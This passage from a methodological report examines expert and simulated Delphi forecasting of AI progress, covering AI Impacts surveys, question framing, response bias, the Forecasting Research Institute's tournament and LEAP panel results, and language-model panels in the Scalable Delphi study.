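Asking about every task instead of most tasks can also add decades to a forecast. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to automate various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median date for a 50% chance was 25 years away for 90% of tasks and 50 years away for 99%.

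With a looser definition, panelists may disagree about whether the event has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews about artificial general intelligence. The term meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 4% thought it impossible. The poll is small and may not be representative, but it suggests that a panel should settle whether an event has already happened before forecasting its date.

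### Asking for a year or a probability

In each AI Impacts survey, the organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of two ways of giving dates. Half said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The choice shouldn't matter, because someone who thinks HLMI will become 50% likely in 20 years should also give a 50% probability of HLMI within 20 years.

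In 2023, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years among respondents asked for years, and after 34 years among those asked for probabilities. More than 800 people answered each version. Asking for probabilities had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap in 2023.

A factor of two is 0.69 on the log scale. The standard error of the median was 0.32 in the earlier example of ten-person panels, so this framing effect is more than twice the typical sampling error of a small panel. Recruiting more people would not reduce the framing effect. Feedback probably wouldn't either, because everyone would see a median that came from the same version of the question.

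Delphi organisers could ask each panelist for both years and probabilities in the first round, then show them where their answers conflict. The AI Impacts surveys can't show how people would resolve such conflicts, because each respondent was asked for only one of the two. In the 2023 survey, about 200 of 2,752 participants gave impossible answers, in which the probability fell as the deadline moved later. The survey team had to discard these, but Delphi organisers could return them for correction.

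### How the dates have moved

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the results of the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The table compares them with those of the earlier surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
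| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Some of these figures differ slightly between publications. For example, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally gave a date of 2059 for HLMI, 37 years after the survey.

Portfolio describes the wait for HLMI as shrinking from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, so the forecast date itself moved 19 years earlier. Nearly all of that movement came after 2022. The date had moved by only one year in the previous six, then moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, far more than chance would explain.

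ChatGPT appeared between those two surveys, as did two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. Researchers may have been responding to what the new systems could do, or to what people around them were saying. Their forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 were forecast to arrive earlier than before and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, which left less room for large changes, but the change for HLMI was also large as a proportion, with the expected wait falling by more than a third. Forecasts for distant and loosely defined events seem to change more easily.

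Not every comparison shows timelines shrinking. The date by which HLMI was 10% likely moved from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, but the two forecasts did not become more consistent in relative terms, because full automation went from being 3.7 times as far away as HLMI to 4.1 times.

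Many researchers have taken more than one of these surveys, but the published comparisons are between whole groups, so they don't show whether an individual would give the same date twice. The nearly unchanged date between 2016 and 2022 could reflect steady opinions, or large individual changes that cancelled out. A standing group such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to measuring individual changes. A Delphi organiser can also ask panelists the same question twice within a few days, before giving any feedback. If their estimates of the years remaining typically change by 20% with no new information, a 20% change after feedback is weak evidence that the feedback had an effect.

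### Who answers

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2023 they expected it 11 years sooner than all other respondents. If that gap held in a ten-person panel, the average date would be about 6.6 years earlier with eight such members than with two. Neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect, but each group in those comparisons had only about 35 to 65 people, which could be too few to detect a moderate effect.

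Evidence on the effect of research field is mixed. Adding authors from four more venues to the original two hardly changed the HLMI date in the 2023 survey. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the conference people attended had a significant effect on every forecast. Those at HLAI, a conference on human-level AI, gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. The AI Impacts venues cover a broad range of AI research, while HLAI attracts people who are especially interested in human-level AI, so interest in the topic may matter more than research field.

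Recruitment can also give such people too much weight. Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, while only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The conference group was also the keenest to take part. An organiser who invites researchers to forecast the arrival of human-level AI could get a similar panel.

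AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing its topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offering $50 or an equivalent reward. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one finished the survey. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but also that many of the dates were rough guesses. A Delphi panel that starts from such guesses has more to gain from sharing reasons, but its members may be quicker to copy the median.

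To check for non-response bias, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had answered in 2023 and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in a 2019 survey, whose respondents had published less influential work than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics.

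Some of these biases can't have changed the dates much. About 39% of the 2023 respondents had studied in Asia. If researchers who studied there answered at 84% of the average rate, they made up about 46% of the people invited. Correcting for this would make the HLMI date less than a year earlier, compared with the 17-year effect of framing. But public information isn't enough to tell whether the 85% who didn't answer hold different views for reasons unrelated to where they studied or work.

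### Employers and anonymity

Staff at the companies that build the most advanced models were probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey. According to Portfolio, the survey team believes this is because those companies now publish less at the venues where it recruits. The organizers of a small panel can directly invite such staff, who may know of unpublished results.

Panelists who work at AI companies may have reasons to slant their answers. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also note that AI companies may hesitate to share data on how far they have automated research, because of competitors, regulators and their reputations. The same pressures could affect an employee who joins a panel, but the surveys provide no direct evidence that they do. Sarma and colleagues also write that people with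 similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data, so a panelist's employer is a poor guide to their forecast.

Organisers could publish separate results for company staff and academics, but in a small panel this can reveal individual answers. If a panel of ten has one member from each of two AI companies, the median for either company is one person's answer. Even if organisers combine the two into one group, each can work out the other's answer from the group's median. In a survey of thousands, organisers can publish such comparisons without identifying anyone.

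The organisers of these surveys also have interests. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have both supported work on risks from AI, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts says it has had little incentive to please its funders because money for this work has been easy to find. Survey organisers can influence answers through the invitation and the wording of questions. Delphi organisers also control the feedback, so readers have more reason to ask who they are and to see what they sent panellists.

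### News between rounds

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, an AI company, each estimated that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI models can complete at a given success rate, doubles about every four months. At that pace it would grow by 68% to 100% during such a study. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that in 2023 the best systems could complete only those AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and that they can now complete some that take hours or days.

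A panelist should change their date only if progress was faster or slower than they expected. One who expected the time horizon to double has learned little when it does. But the surveys suggest that researchers' dates move quickly. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 survey and 5 years earlier in the 14 months after it. At those rates, it would move by one to three years during a three-and-a-half-month study, even if the organisers sent no feedback.

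Results also age before they are published. Saeri and colleagues ran the three rounds of their AI risk study in late 2025 and published it in June 2026, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The 2024 AI Impacts survey took 21 months to be published, so its date of 2042 reflects what researchers thought before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI starts to transform the economy in the late 2020s.

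Organisers can separate the effect of feedback from the effect of news by giving feedback to different panelists at different times. Suppose they randomly divide twenty researchers into two groups and send everyone three questionnaires on the same dates. Group A sees the panel's answers and reasons before the second questionnaire, and Group B sees them only before the third. Between the first two questionnaires, both groups read the same news and have the same chance to reconsider, but only Group A has feedback. If the typical forecast falls from 10 years to 7 in Group A and from 10 to 8 in Group B, the extra one-year fall in Group A is an estimate of the effect of feedback. Everyone has received feedback by the third questionnaire, so the study also produces an ordinary Delphi forecast.

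Group B's two-year change reflects both news and second thoughts. The organisers can estimate the effect of second thoughts by asking Group B again a few days after the first questionnaire, when there has been little news. They could instead recruit ten new people to answer for the first time at the time of the second questionnaire, who would have seen the news but have no earlier answer to reconsider.

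This design works only if the groups don't talk to each other about the study, which is hard to ensure when panelists are colleagues. Small groups also make the estimate imprecise. If changes in the natural logarithms of individual waiting times have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of 0.13. The effect of feedback in the example, the difference between 8 years and 7, is also 0.13 on that scale, so it could easily be due to chance. Each group would need about 40 people for the effect to reach two standard errors. A single small panel therefore can't measure the effect of feedback reliably, but researchers could combine results from several panels that used the same design.

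A simpler remedy is to shorten the study so that less news arrives between rounds. The reef study's participants discussed their answers for ten days, and the first repliCATS groups took about half an hour per finding. A panel of AI researchers could complete two rounds within a week, though its members would have less time to read one another's reasons. In a longer study, organisers can ask panelists why they revised, as MacLennan's team did, and list new events as a possible reason, though the panelists' answers are less reliable than a comparison between random groups.

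## Expert forecasts of AI progress that have come due

AI has generally done better on tests than experts and superforecasters expected. The clearest evidence comes from two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute, a four-month tournament in 2022 and a standing panel that it has surveyed since June 2025. Neither is a Delphi study, but the institute can compare the forecasts from both with results. The results so far cover forecasts made at most about three years ahead.

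### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It had 169 participants. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a social media post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts came from several fields, so only some specialised in AI. Everyone forecast the main risks, and each participant also received a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions.

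In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described the four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts worked with experts from all the fields. They could then revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together, and asked everyone to update again.
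4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made a final update.

Participants gave their reasons at every stage and wrote about five million words in total.

As in a Delphi study, the first stage produced an aggregate forecast, and participants could revise their own forecasts later. But they had months of written discussion within a team rather than a summary from the organisers. One participant later recalled teammates as "just a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", so rank probably had little influence.

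The sign-up form from Phil Tetlock's research team, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said that applicants would compete on both the accuracy of their forecasts and the persuasiveness of their reasons. Accuracy is hard to reward when the answer is decades away, so for long-range questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts. A participant who expects the others' median to be 10% scores well if it is 11%, whatever eventually happens. This encourages people to understand views they don't share, but it can't reward someone for knowing that everyone else is wrong.

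### How far the arguments moved anyone

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views over four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Forecasters in the tournament predicted the date of the first "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. Forecasters also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.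 Hadshar reports how the spread of central estimates changed during the tournament.

| Question | Group | Number of forecasters | Change in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | Superforecasters | 32–34 | −38% |
| Date of advanced AI | AI experts | 9 | +35% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters | 27–32 | −42% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | AI experts | 5 | +207% |

The superforecasters converged, as Delphi panels usually do, while the AI experts moved further apart. But in a group of five, one person can cause most of such a change. If five experts answer 45%, 45%, 50%, 50% and 55%, and the expert at 55% moves to 75%, the standard deviation triples while the median stays at 50%. People dropping out may also have affected the spread. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 19% of superforecasters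 and 51% of experts dropped out.

The organisers and the participants explain the lack of movement differently. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because they were unlikely to be proved wrong about the distant future. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were.

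Participants who commented on the institute's announcement mentioned more practical problems. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had never changed their mind in a written comment thread and wanted calls instead. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. These are a few people's memories, but the first two problems could also affect a Delphi study that exchanges written reasons over several months.

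More time might not have helped. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, and according to Karger, each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it. By the end they understood one another's arguments but had barely converged. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might settle the dispute. The two sides began about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected the best of these questions to narrow that gap by only about one point.

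The sceptics and the worried group agreed much more about capabilities than about risk. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. If a Delphi panel drawn from both groups had been asked only for that probability, its members would have seemed to agree almost completely, even though they expected very different consequences.

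### The first scores

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to four AI results, including results on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

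| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every result a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but always below 50%. The olympiad is the simplest to score. If it is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts have one of 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The benchmark probabilities are harder to judge, because forecasters who spread their probability over many possible scores will give a low probability to any narrow range.

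The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute combined all 38 questions. Among superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

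The climate questions may help explain why the experts had no overall advantage. Participants had to forecast the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air that year.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen cost per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
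| Carbon dioxide captured, in millions of tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected too much progress here, and the experts overestimated it by more. For carbon capture, the experts' forecast was too high by a factor of 60 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 32. The AI experts and the climate experts were largely different people, but in both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about these two technologies. Specialists may therefore forecast better than generalists only when their own field is moving quickly.

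Two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The institute explains that these baselines were hard to beat because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. The no-change formula would have failed on the AI benchmarks, which is another reason not to treat the overall score as a measure of skill at forecasting AI.

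Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between the tournament's groups. There was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend. For an organiser with a limited budget, combining several people's forecasts seems to matter more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. A trend line also takes almost no effort to add as a baseline.

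### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In its second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute asks the same group new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The organisers sought prominent people policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. About a third of the experts work on AI policy, and only 20 work for one of five leading AI companies. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for comparison.

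The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote an average of 92 words to explain a forecast. For many questions they gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentile values, as Dalkey's students did in some of his experiments. The organisers also turned some of the panel's written answers, such as lists of AI's limitations, into forecasting questions for a later survey. This resembles the opening round of a Delphi study in which the panel suggests the items.

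LEAP lacks the step that defines Delphi, a round in which members see one another's answers and then revise their own. Murphy and colleagues present it as a series of surveys, and their summary of the method describes no such round. But the institute publishes the results, so members can read the panel's medians before a question comes up again. Any change in their forecasts between surveys could therefore reflect news, second thoughts or the published medians.

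The experts stated their uncertainty, so Murphy's team could compare it with the disagreement between them. Across the questions that allowed this comparison, 51% of the total variation came from differences between experts' forecasts and 49% from the uncertainty within each expert's forecast. The standard deviation of the central estimates would then be only about 71% of the standard deviation of the combined distribution. The spread of central estimates therefore understates the total uncertainty, as it did in Dalkey's experiments, but by less.

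Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups, even though individuals disagreed widely. Recruiting one person from each profession may therefore add less variety of opinion to a panel of ten than the organiser hopes. Asking candidates for a rough forecast before choosing the panel would show more directly whether they disagree.

### The dispute over the scenario question

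LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, develop new cures and compress years of research into days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance of matching reality most closely, and the slow scenario a 28% chance.

Readers objected that the survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Suppose one panelist is sure that 23% will choose the rapid scenario, while another sees a 70% chance that 10% will choose it and a 30% chance that 53% will. The second panelist's expected share is also 23% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 53%), so both might give the same answer, even though the first is certain that most panelists will not choose the rapid scenario and the second sees a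 30% chance that most will.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording to say that, on average, experts expect 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The original figure therefore can't be scored as a probability. This kind of misreading could do more damage in a Delphi study, because organisers might send the mislabelled number back to the panel for comment.

There has been at least one other complaint about how the institute summarises LEAP. Good Judgment, the company that manages the superforecasters, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a blog post on the fifth survey left out important detail about when the superforecasters expected AI to beat the institute's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that forecast, but readers can check its complaint because the institute also published the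 full results.

### Early results from LEAP

Few of LEAP's forecasts have come due, but some already look too cautious. In the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate for the end of 2026. The longest time horizon measured by the time the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

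On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast, and an increase of only about 10% in the remaining seven months would reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. The result does not settle the question, because the forecasts are for the end of the year and one unusually strong model could account for most of the year's progress. Still, an expert giving a central estimate in May should probably have gone well above 3.4 hours.

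The experts also gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2030. The superforecasters put the same chance at 2028, and the public at 2037.

| Period | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the survey to the end of 2026 | 7 months | 7 months |
| From the end of 2026 to an eight-hour horizon | 39 months | 20 months |

These figures are based on the eight-hour horizon arriving at the end of the stated year, and they combine medians that may come from different people. Even so, the experts as a group seem to have expected AI progress to slow by a factor of more than five. Continuing a four-month doubling time from Mythos's result would have given an eight-hour horizon before the end of 2026. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power or the difficulty of longer tasks. Delphi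 organisers could show each panelist the growth rate implied by their answers and ask whether they meant it.

LEAP's forecasts for mathematics look cautious too. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra has probably passed 75% on the easier tiers as well, four years earlier than the median forecast. The comparison isn't exact, because the benchmark's operator corrected errors in many of the problems in June 2026.

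The panel also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. Scoring the forecast should wait until mathematicians have checked what the result proves.

### A question asked twice

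The eighth survey repeated a question from the first survey, which took place nine months earlier. Panelists gave probabilities for how important AI would be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans.

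| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison covers only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so new participants can't explain the change. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so most of the large changes cancelled out in the averages. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

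It is hard to say how much of this movement reflects learning. Nine months of AI news could have made people more impressed, but some may have interpreted "a technology of the century" differently the second time.

### Dates for AGI

The eighth survey also asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. This time the question clearly asked panelists for the probability that a majority of LEAP members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. It also asked in which year they would expect this if it happened.

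The median expert gave an 80% chance that panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, the medians imply only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of agreement by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which linear interpolation between the published dates puts in 2057 or 2058.

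The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. They expected AI to manage METR's eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did, too. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than its AI experts did. The people and definitions differ between the projects, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect consistently slower progress than experts. An organiser who invites a superforecaster to provide a sceptical view could instead get a forecast of faster progress.

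### One surprise or several

These results could mean that experts consistently underestimate AI progress, or they could reflect one unexpected development, the rapid improvement of language models, that several tests measured in slightly different ways. Tournament participants submitted their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

Whether the four AI results are treated as independent makes a large difference when comparing the two groups. For simplicity, each group can be treated as a single forecaster. The experts gave the four results 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If all four followed from the same development, they should count roughly once, and the evidence would favour the experts by only about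 3 to 1, which is too weak to show that AI experts are generally better at forecasting AI.

Correlation between the tests does less to excuse the low probabilities. The chance that four things all happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. So however closely the forecasters thought the tests were connected, the superforecasters implicitly gave all four results at most a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave them at most 8.6%. A well-calibrated forecaster should be this surprised only rarely.

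These results also reflect some selection. For the olympiad question, forecasters predicted the year AI would win gold, and the institute could score their answers by 2025 only because AI succeeded early. This selection makes forecasters look more cautious than they are.

LEAP provides a partly separate test, because its members had seen how wrong the 2022 forecasts were and could correct for that mistake. Their forecasts for METR's time horizon and FrontierMath still look low, which makes it less plausible that the 2022 errors were due to a single unlucky surprise. Experts probably tend to underestimate how quickly AI's scores will rise on mathematics and programming tests, but two projects from a period of fast progress can't show whether they would also notice a slowdown in time.

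### From benchmarks to broad capabilities

There is only weak evidence that an organiser should respond by moving distant AI dates earlier, or by giving more weight on those dates to whoever did best on the benchmarks. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, and one strong system can settle the forecast on the day of its release. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation and includes a limit on cost. A few kinds of work that are difficult or expensive for AI to do could delay AGI for years after every current benchmark has become too easy.

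Short-term forecasts also reveal little about the assumptions that matter most in long-term ones. Suppose one forecaster thinks a capability doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every seven. After eight months their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.8, which a noisy test might not detect. After five years they differ by a factor of 86. A third forecaster could agree with the first for the next year but expect progress to stop in 2028, and early results would not distinguish the two.

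The tournament provided no evidence that short-range accuracy shows whose long-range forecasts to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. Those risk estimates also depend on how people and governments react, and 38 questions from several fields may be too few to reveal much about skill. Still, the result gives organisers no basis for using early scores to choose between a panelist who says 2035 and another who says 2070.

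Some participants' long-range forecasts were inconsistent, an error that a good record on next year's test scores won't correct. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.8% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only 3% that it would do so by 2100. The 23 AI experts gave medians of 15% and 5% for the same dates. If every respondent had been consistent, the median for the later date could not have been lower.

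The next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts' Brier score will be 0.83 and the superforecasters' 0.98. If he hasn't, the scores will be 0.008 and 0.0001, a negligible difference.

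## Panels simulated with language models

Researchers can now run a Delphi study in minutes by having language models play the experts. This makes it easy to change the number of rounds or panelists, but the results describe the models rather than human experts. In the one study that directly compared groups of different models with groups of copies of one model, feedback helped only the mixed groups.

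### How Scalable Delphi works

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used language models for every role, including the organiser's. Its usual panel had five members, all running on the same model. Each received a different persona, a short description of an expert to imitate. For questions about cyberattacks, the personas were a network defender, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

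All the panelists read the same evidence. The rounds follow the usual Delphi procedure, except that a language model mediates and writes the anonymous summary of estimates and arguments. The panel's answer is usually the mean or median of the final estimates. Repeating a human panel's study of ten quantities this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the method's accuracy on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which measure how often AI systems find, exploit or repair software flaws. They hid one system's success rate, showed the panel the other systems' rates and descriptions of all the systems, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. The table gives the average error of these estimates in percentage points.

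| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Guessing the average of the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels did well, but their accuracy is not evidence for the Delphi method, because they answered only once and saw no feedback. The task was also easier than forecasting, because panelists could compare the hidden system with others whose scores they saw. One panelist, for example, estimated GPT-4o's score at about 30% because it seemed weaker than systems that scored 38% and 60% but stronger than one that scored 22.5%. On CyberGym, the panels were least accurate when the hidden system had outperformed every system they could see. Forecasts of capability timelines usually concern systems better than any that exist.

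The models probably hadn't memorised the answers. BountyBench and CyberGym appeared after both models' knowledge cutoffs, but an early version of Cybench appeared before them, so Lorenz and Fritz asked each model to recall the Cybench results without any other information. The errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, around three to four times the panels' errors. On Cybench results published after the cutoffs, the panels' errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points.

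The panels relied on general knowledge about AI systems. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and results on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Panelists who guess near the average of the visible scores would produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average.

### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies, using two rounds each time. None has known answers, so these comparisons measure agreement with people rather than accuracy.

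In the first study, Murray and colleagues (2025) had asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely attackers were to develop working malware with help from AI models of varying ability. The two human panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5.0 points of one of them, so it was at least 11.6 points from the other. When human panels disagree this much, a simulated panel can match one of them and still be badly wrong.

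In the second study, Steve Barrett and colleagues asked nine experts how AI would change ransomware attacks. The simulated panels' medians were close to the experts' for probabilities but not for counts. Given a baseline of 10 groups of attackers, the experts' median estimate for the most capable AI was 30 groups, while the GPT-5.1 panel's was 27 and the Opus 4.1 panel's was 175.

The third study, by Bamber and colleagues (2019), estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. The published study could have been in the models' training data, but their estimates did not match its results.

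One ransomware question shows how feedback can spread a misunderstanding. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose an average of $550,000. The organisers wanted panelists to start from $550,000, but with each model, four of the five panelists started from 30% of that figure, or $165,000. The fifth Opus 4.1 panelist read the question as intended and answered $575,000 for the least capable AI, while the other four answered between $170,000 and $180,000. After seeing the mediator's summary, the fifth panelist noted that it was an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000.

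If the other four had kept their answers, the mean would have fallen from $254,000 to $194,000, further from the intended figure, and the median would have stayed at $175,000. The panelists would have agreed more closely, but on the answer to a different question from the one intended. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten panelists' first answers were within 6% of $550,000.

### Different models and copies of one model

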